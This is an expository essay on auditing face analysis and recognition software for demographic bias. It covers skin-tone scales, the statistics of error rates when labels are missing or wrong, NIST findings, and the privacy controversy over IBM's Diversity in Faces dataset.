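Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected skin tone for FairFace because it depends heavily on lighting and could not separate groups such as East Asian and White people. *Skin Deep* found four papers that used racial terms as skin tone values, including one with a category called "Asian-skin".

Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. It began with four types for white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. A photograph does not show whether somebody burns, so annotators usually go by colour. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020), which describes a recognition competition unrelated to the FairFace dataset, reproduces instructions to compare each face with templates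 for the six types and pick the closest. The instructions also tell annotators to label biological sex, which they cannot reliably see in a photograph either.

The newer Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten colours and is meant to represent more people. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared both scales with their own ten-colour scale, which they based on skin colour meter measurements of 2,517 faces. They measured colour in CIELAB, a standard system with three numbers: lightness (L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white), position between green and red (a\*), and position between blue and yellow (b\*). The volunteers' skin lightness ranged from about 30 to 70.

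In one experiment, 1,747 people rated their own skin tone. In another, 1,523 people rated skin tone in photographs of eight others, each captured by three cameras on the same day. The photograph ratings did not use the Fitzpatrick scale.

| | Fitzpatrick | Monk | Cook and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Lightness points per step, in self-ratings | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
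| Variation in self-ratings explained by measured colour, race and other factors | 30% | 57% | 61% |
| Shift in photograph ratings with the darkest camera, in lightness points | not tested | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Shift with the race of the person shown, in lightness points | not tested | 17.6 | 13.3 |

The Fitzpatrick scale did worst. Its steps are so far apart in lightness that the volunteers' whole range covers fewer than three of them. The new scale's advantage over Monk's is smaller, and the researchers were judging their own scale, whose colours came from the same kind of measurements they used to score it.

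The camera that produced the darkest pictures made faces 21.7 points darker than the reference camera did, a difference of more than half the range among the volunteers. The raters mostly corrected for this, presumably because they could see that the whole photograph was dark.

Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all rated White people about two steps lighter than Black people with the same measured lightness. The photographs showed only eight people, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But it is consistent with the self-ratings, in which White volunteers chose lighter colours than others with equally light skin. Perceived skin tone labels therefore partly reflect perceived race, which using skin tone was supposed to avoid.

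Cook and colleagues also measured the raters' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 for no consistency to 1 for identical ratings. It was between 0.81 and 0.89 for the Monk scale and between 0.90 and 0.92 for their own scale, depending on the camera. The values are high partly because the team picked people with the lightest and darkest skin in each group, who are easy to tell apart. The raters still shared the bias despite their high agreement.

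### Measuring skin colour by software

Software that computes skin colour from pixels avoids raters' bias. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, use two numbers, lightness and hue. The hue is an angle that shows whether skin looks more red or more yellow:

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

Suppose two faces both have a lightness of 60, but one has an a\* of 12 and a b\* of 18, and the other has an a\* of 18 and a b\* of 12. Their hue angles are about 56° and 34°. Thong and colleagues set the border between red and yellow at 55°, so the first face counts as yellow and the second as red. Both faces would get the same score on a scale from light to dark.

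To get these numbers, the software picks out the skin in the picture, converts its pixels to CIELAB and sorts them into five clusters. It then averages the three lightest clusters, which reduces the influence of shadows and beards.

When skin is measured by both lightness and hue, 66% of the faces in FFHQ, Nvidia's collection of Flickr portraits, have light skin, and only 4.7% have skin that is both dark and yellow. Hue also affects how software behaves. When Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make faces redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's software in recognising that a person was not smiling fell from 81% to 70%. An audit that classified skin only as light or dark would miss this effect.

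When Thong and colleagues simulated changes in the direction and strength of the light, skin lightness moved by up to 6 points while hue stayed stable. They tested only a few images and did not change the colour of the light. They acknowledge that colour casts, make-up and flushed cheeks can make skin look redder than it is, so hue is not a reliable measure of a person's real skin colour in web photographs. They intend hue to describe the colour in the picture, which is what the software under test receives.

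Neither a scale nor a formula can recover someone's real skin colour from an uncontrolled photograph. Partly for this reason, Moussi and colleagues labelled ethnicity rather than skin tone. They point to two pictures of Barack Obama in their dataset in which the lighting makes his skin tone look different. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin colour as a continuous quantity instead of dividing it into types. This prevents disputes about where one type ends, but the values come from a company's proprietary model, which outsiders cannot easily check.

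### Whether anyone should guess race or gender from a face

Some critics object to guessing race or gender from faces, even when the guess is accurate. Scheuerman and colleagues place racial labelling in a history that includes apartheid South Africa, where officials classified people by race to segregate them. They also note that Chinese authorities use software trained to pick out faces that look Uyghur. Labels collected to make software fairer can also be used to train software of that kind.

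Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, found that commercial facial analysis services were consistently worse at classifying the gender of transgender people. Software that offers only "male" and "female" will always misclassify non-binary people. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), in *Auto-essentialization*, argue that such software continues a colonial practice of using the gender binary to control people.

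The usual defense of labeling people by appearance is that discrimination often depends on how they look to others. A shop guard may follow a customer because of the customer's apparent race, without knowing how the customer identifies. Khan and Fu, who are critical of racial categories, report the argument by Alex Hanna and colleagues that researchers cannot ignore these categories, because the one others assign to a person affects that person's life. Without labels based on appearance, an auditor could not show that a system treats people who look Black worse than others.

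The need for audits is a good reason to label faces, but a much weaker reason to distribute a classifier that can label any stranger. FairFace has led to both, since its labels support tests of other systems, and anyone who downloads a model trained on them can sort people by race without their knowledge. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who created FairFace, observed in 2019 that most commercial providers had stopped offering race classifiers after embarrassing mistakes. An auditor can limit the harm by keeping perceived labels private, deleting them after the test, and recording them as somebody's judgement instead of the person's race.

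### Which labels suit which audit

Self-reported labels are suited to studying how well a system works for members of a group. A police force that wants to know whether its software falsely matches Black people more often should ask test participants how they identify, as the National Physical Laboratory did. The results can then be compared with census figures, which are also mostly self-reported. Self-report is also the only way to find out whether a gender classifier misgenders people, because an annotator judging by appearance may make the same mistake.

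Perceived labels suit questions about how people or systems respond to appearance, such as whether a captioning program describes people who look Black differently, or whether an officer reviewing possible matches is more likely to accept a wrong one when the suspect looks Asian. For these questions, several annotators from different backgrounds should label each face, and the auditor should keep every answer. A face that annotators disagree about may be treated differently from one they all place in the same group, and a majority vote would hide the difference.

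Skin colour measured with a meter is useful for studying cameras, such as whether a passport gate underexposes dark skin, while colour computed from the picture is useful for studying how software processes the pixels. Thong and colleagues used colour computed from pictures to show that Twitter's image-cropping program selected lighter faces over darker ones about 61% of the time.

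## What a fairness audit can measure when labels are missing or wrong

An auditor with a reliable label for every face only has to count the failures in each group. Researchers have done this with commercial software since 2018 and found large gaps between groups that did not show in overall error rates. When labels are missing or partly wrong, an auditor can learn much less than one would expect from the size of the dataset.

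### What audits with labels have found

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first labelled two existing benchmarks by skin type and found that about 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. So they built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person's final Fitzpatrick skin type. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label that was one type off usually left the person in the same group.

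| Share of people misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. There were about 270 of them, so chance could move their error rate by five or six points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap.

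Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone to check whether poor photographs might explain the errors, because the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others. The South African portraits were consistent, and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The three classifiers' error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, much the same as before. The researchers do not conclude that skin colour itself causes the errors, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

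In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested software from the three companies in the 2018 audit after the companies had updated it. Overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and those for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2018 audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Publicity seems to have led the companies in the first audit to improve their software, although the test set was known by then and a company could have tuned its software to similar portraits.

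These results do not directly apply to recognition software, which compares identities instead of guessing a trait. NIST's 2019 study of recognition algorithms used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. False matches were more common among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, but results varied widely between algorithms.

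The gaps persist in newer results. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by one of the NIST scientists behind the 2019 study, reports that a 2023 algorithm set to a single threshold wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the choice of training pictures matters. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps are narrowing in the newest software for estimating age, which is a different task.

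NIST has no record of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead, according to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). To make country of birth a more reliable proxy for ethnicity, it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents and left out places such as France, the UK and the US. The results are therefore more informative about people born in Nigeria or Poland than about Black people born in London. Some sex labels also conflict, with about 0.2% of the people in one gallery listed as male in one photograph and female in another.

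### Why false matches differ more than false non-matches

False non-matches come mainly from bad photographs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a camera can disadvantage a group by underexposing dark skin, or by capturing the faces of very tall or short people at an angle because nobody adjusted it. An operator can fix both problems. False matches differ between groups even in high-quality portraits, because an algorithm may give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another. NIST suggests this can happen when the training data includes too few people from a group.

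A small difference in scores becomes a large difference in false match rates because operators set the threshold far into the tail of the score distribution. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About three pairs of strangers in 100,000 would score above it, which is the overall rate NIST uses to compare groups. If another group's scores average one standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only three standard deviations above their average, and the rate is 135 in 100,000, or 43 times as high.

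The same shift raises the false non-match rate by a smaller factor because false non-matches are not as rare. If the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the average score of same-person pairs, the false non-match rate is 1%. Lowering a group's scores by one standard deviation raises its rate to about 9%. This also helps explain why balancing the training data is not enough. Linghu and colleagues note that balancing can bring the groups' average scores closer together, but deployed systems depend on the tail of the score distribution.

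Age is an exception, because false non-matches also differ greatly between age groups. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs were taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. Better lighting would not have helped much, since their faces had changed.

### What an overall error rate says about a group

Without any labels, an auditor knows only the overall error rate. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the images, the overall rate $E$ is a weighted average of the group's error rate $e_1$ and everyone else's, $e_0$:

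$$E = w\,e_1 + (1-w)\,e_0$$

If the software fails on 30 of 1,000 photographs, its overall error rate is 3%. If 100 of those photographs are of people in the group, the group's error rate could be any whole percentage from 0%, where all 30 failures fall on other people, to 30%, where they all fall on the group. For example, the software fails on 30 photographs if both error rates are 3% (3 failures in the group and 27 outside it), and also if the group's rate is 12% and everyone else's is 2% (12 and 18). Because the total is the same in both cases, collecting a million more unlabelled photographs would not help to tell a biased system from a fair one.

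If a group makes up a share $w$ of the images and the overall error rate is $E$, the group's error rate can be at most $E/w$, or 100% if that is smaller. A low overall error rate therefore limits how high the group's error rate can be. At an overall rate of 0.3%, a group that makes up 10% of the images can have an error rate of at most 3%. For a group that makes up 1% of the images, however, an overall rate of 3% is consistent with any group error rate from 0% to 100%.

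Gender Shades shows how wide the range can be. Microsoft's software misclassified 6.3% of the faces, and 21.3% of all the faces tested belonged to darker-skinned women. From those two figures alone, an auditor could conclude only that the error rate for darker-skinned women was between 0% and 29.6%. The actual rate, calculated using the labels, was 20.8%.

The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, an older US government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's software had the same error rate for each group on IJB-A as it did on the balanced set, its overall error rate would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%. Its real rate on IJB-A was probably higher, since the pictures are less controlled than the official portraits in the balanced set.

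### Wrong labels that shrink a gap

Auditors more often have labels that are partly wrong, usually because an annotator or a classifier assigned them. Suppose that the software's true error rate is $r_1$ for group 1 and $r_0$ for group 0. Of the images labelled group 1, a share $q_1$ really belong to it. Of those labelled group 0, a share $q_0$ actually belong to group 1. If the label errors are unrelated to the software's errors within each true group, the two measured rates are mixtures of the true ones:

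$$m_1 = q_1 r_1 + (1-q_1)\,r_0 \qquad m_0 = q_0 r_1 + (1-q_0)\,r_0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$m_1 - m_0 = (q_1 - q_0)(r_1 - r_0)$$

For example, let the true error rates be 10% for group 1 and 2% for group 0, with $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.1$. The images labelled group 1 have an error rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. Those labelled group 0 have a rate of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. The measured gap is 5.6 points and the true gap is 8 points.

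Label errors of this kind make software look fairer than it is. They cannot create a gap where there is none, or reverse a gap as long as $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$. An auditor who knows both shares can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by $q_1 - q_0$, which is 0.7 here.

The shares depend on the relative sizes of the groups as well as on the annotators. If annotators label 90% of the images in each group correctly and the groups are equally large, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, so a gap of 8 points shrinks to 6.4. If group 1 makes up only 10% of the images, the annotators correctly place 9% of all images in it and wrongly place another 9% there. Half of the images labelled group 1 then belong to group 0, and the gap shrinks to 3.9 points. The label accuracy reported for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how reliable an audit of another will be.

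### Wrong labels on the pictures where the software fails

The formula fails when the labels and the software are wrong on the same images, as can easily happen with dark or blurred faces. In a hypothetical audit with 100 images of each group, the software fails on 10 images in group 1 and 2 in group 0. The labels are right except that 8 of group 1's failures are labeled as group 0.

| | With correct labels | With 8 wrong labels |
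|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 failures in 100 images (10%) | 2 failures in 92 images (2.2%) |
| Group 0 | 2 failures in 100 images (2%) | 10 failures in 108 images (9.3%) |

The measured gap is reversed, although 96% of the labels are correct. Five wrong labels would have been enough to reverse it, giving 5.3% for group 1 and 6.7% for group 0. Dividing by $q_1 - q_0$ widens the reversed gap from 7.1 points to 7.7.

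Mislabeling can also exaggerate a gap. If poor lighting makes lighter-skinned people look darker, an annotator may put their failed images in the darker group. Moving both of group 0's failures to group 1 gives error rates of 0% for group 0 and 11.8% for group 1. An auditor who suspects that labels are worse on bad pictures therefore cannot tell, without checking, whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

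A label's average accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness in an audit. In experiments, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) found that more accurate attribute classifiers did not always give better measurements of bias (*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*).

The Brazilian politicians' dataset, whose race labels come from election records, shows how much an audit depends on bad pictures. Diano and colleagues divided the video frames into easy, medium and hard ones and tested how often a network picked the right person from about 70,000 portraits. It was right for 99.97% of the easy frames, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. Only 5% of the frames are hard, but by these figures they account for about 88% of the errors. On the easy and medium frames, accuracy was close to perfect for every racial group. On the hard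 ones, it was highest for white politicians and lowest for yellow and indigenous politicians.

Labels that are missing on hard pictures can hide most of a gap between groups. Before labelling their face detection benchmark, Moussi and colleagues removed every image that contained a tiny, extremely blurred or almost hidden face. This was sensible, because one group's pictures might be blurrier than another's, and the difference would look like bias. Even on the remaining pictures, detection was notably worse for Black people. But their test measures only whether software treats similarly clear faces alike. A person whom a camera regularly films in bad light may care more about how often it fails in use, including on the kinds of pictures the benchmark leaves out.

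Diano and colleagues instead keep hard pictures and advise readers to interpret group gaps together with image difficulty. They count a frame as hard if a recognition network gives it a low similarity to the politician's official portrait. If the network works less well for one group, more of that group's frames will count as hard, and comparing groups only within the hard frames would hide part of the bias. A measure that doesn't use a recognition network, such as blur or brightness, would avoid this.

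The simplest protection against label errors that coincide with the software's errors is to label the person instead of each picture. A politician's declared race is the same for a sharp portrait and a blurred frame, so the label is no less accurate on the frames where the software fails. In datasets sorted by person, annotators can judge the clearest photograph and apply that label to the others. They may still get the person's race wrong, but the error no longer depends on the quality of the picture being tested. This helps least with crowd scenes, where each person may appear only once.

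### Methods for auditing with guessed labels

Researchers in statistics and machine learning have developed several ways to estimate a gap between groups without reliable labels, mostly for lending and other decisions about people. Each method relies on an assumption about the errors in the guessed labels, and that assumption often fails for photographs of faces.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, studied a common practice in US lending, where regulators guess an applicant's race from surname and address. One can assign each applicant to the likeliest group and compare the groups. Alternatively, one can count an applicant with an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 as 0.8 of a member of group 1 and 0.2 of a member of group 0. In their mortgage data, assigning people outright generally exaggerated the gap, and weighting them tended to understate it. The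 weighted estimate of a group's rate differs from the true rate by

$$-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(G, Y \mid Z)]}{P(G=1)}$$

Here $G$ is 1 for members of the group, $Y$ is 1 for a failure, and $Z$ is the information behind the guess. The covariance measures whether members of the group fail more often than other people with the same $Z$. In the example with true error rates of 10% and 2%, suppose half of the images carry each label. Weighting gives error rates of 7.8% and 3.8%, so the gap appears to be 4 points instead of 8. The estimate is correct only if both groups fail equally often among images with the same guess. This condition would usually fail for a biased face recognition system, so the method is least accurate when there is bias to measure.

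In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) avoid such assumptions and calculate the full range of gaps that the data allow. Their method needs a second dataset that shows how the guessed labels relate to the true groups. Among images with the same label, the failures could belong to either group, as long as the totals add up. In the example, 8.4% of the images labelled group 1 are failures and 20% actually belong to group 0, so all of those failures could belong to group 0, or none. Across the images with either label, group 1's error rate lies between 0% and 12.4% and group 0's between 0% and 10.2%. An auditor without any labels who knew that group 1 made up 45% of the images would have calculated the same ranges.

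The bounds are useful only if the labels are wrong less often than the software is. If 98% of the images labelled group 1 really belonged to it, at most 2 in 100 could be failures on people from other groups. With 8.4 failures per 100 images, at least 6.4 would be failures on group 1, so the error rate for the group 1 people in these images would be between 6.5% and 8.6%. Modern face recognition fails on good photographs far less often than that, so the labels would have to be almost perfect. The auditor must also assume that the second dataset was labelled under the same rules, which Khan and Fu's comparison of racial categories across four datasets makes doubtful.

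In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimate the accuracy of guessed demographic labels from how often three classifiers' separate guesses agree. In the simplest case, there are two groups and each classifier is equally accurate for both. If two classifiers have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and err independently, they agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the images. Suppose that classifiers A and B agree on 74% of the images, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If each classifier does better than chance, only accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C fit these figures. The auditor can find these accuracies without any true labels and use them to correct the measured gap between the groups. The guesses can be quite poor, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage for privacy.

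The method depends on the three classifiers making independent mistakes within each true group. Face classifiers probably don't meet this condition, since a badly lit photograph can mislead all of them, and many learned from the same few labelled datasets. If three classifiers were each 90% accurate but made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 100%. It might work better with guesses from different sources, such as a face, a name and a birthplace, but scraped photographs rarely come with all three.

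Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, faced the same problem with US tax records, which do not include race. They calculated a weighted estimate, which should be too low, and a second estimate from a regression on the guessed probability, which should be too high. For yes-or-no labels, the regression amounts to dividing the measured gap by $q_1 - q_0$. From the two estimates, they concluded that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

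The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same guess, members of group 1 must have the higher rate. Within each true group, the rate must not fall as the guess moves closer to group 1. The wrong labels in the table above violate the second condition, because group 1's failures are the images that look least like group 1. For that table, the method would put the gap at 6.5 to 7.7 points in the wrong direction. Elzayn and colleagues could check their conditions on taxpayers whose self-reported race they found in voter records. Creators of scraped datasets usually have no comparable data.

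All of these methods need some true labels to be trustworthy, so it is often better to collect a few good ones where they matter most. A group's error rate equals the overall rate multiplied by the group's share of the failures and divided by its share of all images:

$$e_1 = E \cdot \frac{s}{w}$$

To estimate a demographic group's error rate, an auditor needs to label only a sample of the failures and a sample of all images. Suppose that software fails on 3% of 100,000 photographs. The auditor carefully labels 300 of the 3,000 failures and 1,000 photographs chosen at random, and finds that the group makes up 40% of the failures but 10% of the photographs. The group's error rate is then about 12%, with a margin of roughly three points either way. This takes 1,300 labels instead of 100,000. The failures are often the worst pictures, which are hard to label accurately, so the labels should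 come from the people themselves or from clearer photographs of them.

### Groups too small to measure

Correct labels do not help much if there are only a few people in a group. Xiang and colleagues, whose consent-based dataset combines age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone into 1,234 groups, report a median of nine images per group. Suppose that a system handles all nine without a failure. If its true error rate for the group were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^9$. Setting that to 5% gives

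$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.28$$

A system that makes no errors on nine images could still have an error rate of up to about 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 images without an error.

The calculation assumes the images are independent, but several pictures of one person are not. If the nine images show three people, and the system always succeeds or always fails with a given person, the auditor has only three independent observations, and the limit rises to 63%.

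Small groups can also make a fair system look biased. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 5% for each of 1,234 groups, and each group has nine images. By chance, about 88 groups would still have two or more failures, and so an apparent error rate of at least 22%, which an auditor could mistake for bias. Testing again would distinguish these groups from any that the system really does fail more often, but it would require new images of the same kinds of people.

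Merging groups gives more reliable error rates but can hide differences between them. In 2017 tests, Microsoft's gender classifier misclassified 6.0% of darker-skinned men and 20.8% of darker-skinned women, a combined rate of 12.9%. Whether to merge therefore depends on which differences the auditor already suspects.

Common summary measures are also unreliable when groups are small. NIST divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, a measure that an international standard for such tests also requires. The geometric mean multiplies the rates together, so one small group with no observed errors makes it zero and the ratio undefined. The Gini coefficient, which the standard also requires and Linghu and colleagues use, averages the differences between groups and can still be calculated when one group's rate is zero. But it then counts that group as error-free,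 when the auditor may have too few pictures to see any errors.

### Pairs of faces and the people in the gallery

Face verification is harder to audit because every test compares two photographs. To measure a group's false match rate, the auditor needs pairs of different people from that group, so both labels have to be right. Suppose people from group A almost never match people from group B, and the true false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for pairs in group A and 1 in 10 million for pairs in group B. False matches are then 100 times as frequent for pairs in group A as for pairs in group B.

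If 80% of the people labelled A belong to A, and 90% of those labelled B belong to B, only 64% of the pairs labelled A consist of two people from A, so the measured false match rate for A falls by about a third. Among the pairs labelled B, 1% consist of two people from A. False matches are 100 times as common in these pairs as in pairs from B, so they nearly double the measured rate for B. The measured ratio between the groups is about 35 instead of 100.

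The choice of pairs affects the measured false match rate even when the labels are perfect. If the two groups are equally large and the auditor pairs people at random, half of the pairs combine a person from A with one from B and almost never produce a false match. The overall rate is then about half the rate for pairs within the groups. An operator who sets a threshold on random pairs would get more false matches than expected from impostors who resemble the person they claim to be. Someone using a stolen passport would probably pick one with a similar face. NIST therefore compares strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and Linghu and colleagues discard mixed pairs from two of their test sets.

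In a search, the gallery determines which comparisons the software makes. Grother illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, with false match rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million and no matches between the groups. The expected number of false matches per search is the group's rate times its number in the gallery:

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 0.2 \qquad 80{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.008$$

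A thousand searches for people from each group would therefore produce about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, a ratio of 25, although the underlying false match rates differ by a factor of 100. If the operator had enrolled only 2,000 people from the first group, the same software would produce a ratio of 2.5.

In a NIST test, searches for East Asian women returned false candidates about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. For West African women the factor was about 19. Much of the difference between these two factors may come from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come mostly from a woman's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the rates per comparison were very roughly 60 times as high for East Asian women and 50 times as high for West African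 women as for Eastern European women. The algorithm may therefore have been almost as error-prone for West African women as for East Asian women. NIST warns that the search figures do not carry over to other galleries, and for some algorithms false matches do not rise in proportion to group size.

A test might falsely reassure a police force if the test gallery differs from the force's own. If the force stores photographs of many young Black men, for example, searches for other young Black men will return more false candidates than the same software would with a balanced gallery. An auditor needs to know the demographic mix of both the gallery and the people officers search for, as well as the algorithm's error rates.

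Verification tests also depend on correct identities. Grother points out that suspiciously high scores between supposed strangers can come from one person enrolled under two names. When the false match rate is low, a few such errors are enough to distort it. If a true rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten false matches among a million pairs, ten mislabeled pairs of the same person would double the measured rate. If one group's names have more spellings in the Latin alphabet, duplicates could be more common in that group and create a gap in false match rates that the software did not cause.

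Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, developed a way to estimate error rates without identity labels. They fit one curve to the scores of same-person pairs and another to the scores of different-person pairs, without knowing which pairs are which, and calculate the error rates from the curves. In their experiments, this revealed differences between demographic groups. The auditor still has to know which group each face belongs to, and the curves have to fit the real scores well. The fit is hardest to check at very strict thresholds, such as one that allows one false match per million different-person pairs. Even 2,450 people, who form about three million pairs, would be expected to produce only about three false matches at that threshold, and the pairs are not independent because each person appears in thousands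 of them.

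## Whether auditing for bias justifies collecting more sensitive data

To check whether software makes more errors for some demographic groups than others, an auditor needs face photographs with reliable demographic labels, and privacy law gives such data some of its strictest protection. In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR treats both a person's ethnic origin and a face embedding used to identify them as special category data. The labels that make the audit possible would also let anyone with the file pick out people by ethnicity.

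Collecting more data also burdens some groups more than others. If a dataset has too few pictures of a group, the obvious remedy is to collect more pictures of its members, who may have good reasons to avoid cameras. In 2019, IBM and Google both faced complaints about how they had obtained face images for this purpose.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019, less than a year after Buolamwini and Gebru reported that IBM's software misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) say they wanted researchers to be able to measure how well a dataset covers the variety of human faces. In six of the eight datasets they compared, more than 80% of the faces had lighter skin.

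The IBM team rejected the idea of collecting the face of everyone in the world as impractical and a significant privacy problem, and used Yahoo's list of Flickr pictures instead. A program checked that each picture was still online under a Creative Commons licence, downloaded it and looked for faces. It discarded faces that were small, blurred, black-and-white or turned to the side, which left about 970,000. The program did not select people by age, gender or skin colour, so the collection is as skewed as Flickr's users were, as the team acknowledged.

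IBM then attached 47 numbers to each face. Of these, 28 describe the shape of the head and face, such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Others record symmetry, contrast, pose and image size. For skin colour, the team used the individual typology angle, which combines the lightness and yellowness of the skin pixels:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

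With a yellowness of 18, a face with a lightness of 60 has a skin-tone angle of about 29°, and one with a lightness of 40 has an angle of about −29°. IBM also labelled age and gender, but not race. It labelled each twice, once with a neural network and once with three paid online workers per face. Merler and colleagues warned that the network was probably not fair, because its training data was narrow. The workers split the faces almost evenly between male and female, but the network's gender scores averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that it put many more faces in one category than the workers did.

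The team's evidence that these measurements capture diversity is weak. They scored each one with a formula that ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly their numbers are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of faces in class $i$. The highest possible score is 0.69 for a label with two classes and 1.79 for the head measurements, which the team divided into six ranges. The team concluded that the head measurements show more variation because they scored about 1.78 and the workers' gender labels scored 0.69, but the gender labels were already as varied as two classes allow.

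Diversity in Faces also does not record which pictures show the same person, so nobody could use it to measure how often recognition software fails to match two photographs of one face, although IBM presented it as a step towards fairer face recognition. It was more useful for testing software that guesses gender or age. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists two fairness studies that used it. In one of them, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) studied a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. They needed skin colour labels to find that this protection reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

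### The NBC News report and the dataset's end

In March 2019 NBC News told some of the photographers that IBM had annotated their pictures with face geometry and skin tone. They "were surprised and disconcerted", according to the NBC report as quoted in Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses*. One of them, Greg Peverill-Conti, had more than 700 pictures in the collection. He told reporters that none of the people in them had known about this use, according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*. Harvey (2021), *IBM Diversity in Faces*, analysed a sample and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags.

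IBM replied that it took privacy seriously, had used only publicly available images, had limited access to verified researchers, and let people opt out. Opting out was difficult. Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets* relays NBC's account of one person who asked IBM to delete more than a thousand images and got four deleted. Some photographers were glad that their work might make software more accurate.

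The lawyer David Harlow (2019) defended IBM in *IBM's Facial Recognition Database*, objecting to NBC's word "scraped" because the photographs were licensed. Both descriptions are accurate, since IBM's program copied pictures in bulk, but only those with an open licence. However, the licences came only from the photographers, not from the people in the pictures.

IBM also said that the dataset was for academic use and not for its own products. Brian Brackeen, the founder of the face recognition company Kairos, was sceptical of such assurances in general and called the route from academic datasets to commercial software "the money laundering of facial recognition". The reporting does not show that IBM used this dataset for commercial software.

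Two Illinois men whose pictures were in the dataset later sued IBM and several companies that had allegedly obtained copies. IBM no longer offers the dataset and seems to have withdrawn it without a public explanation. In June 2020 its chief executive told the US Congress that IBM had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software and opposed the use of such software for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

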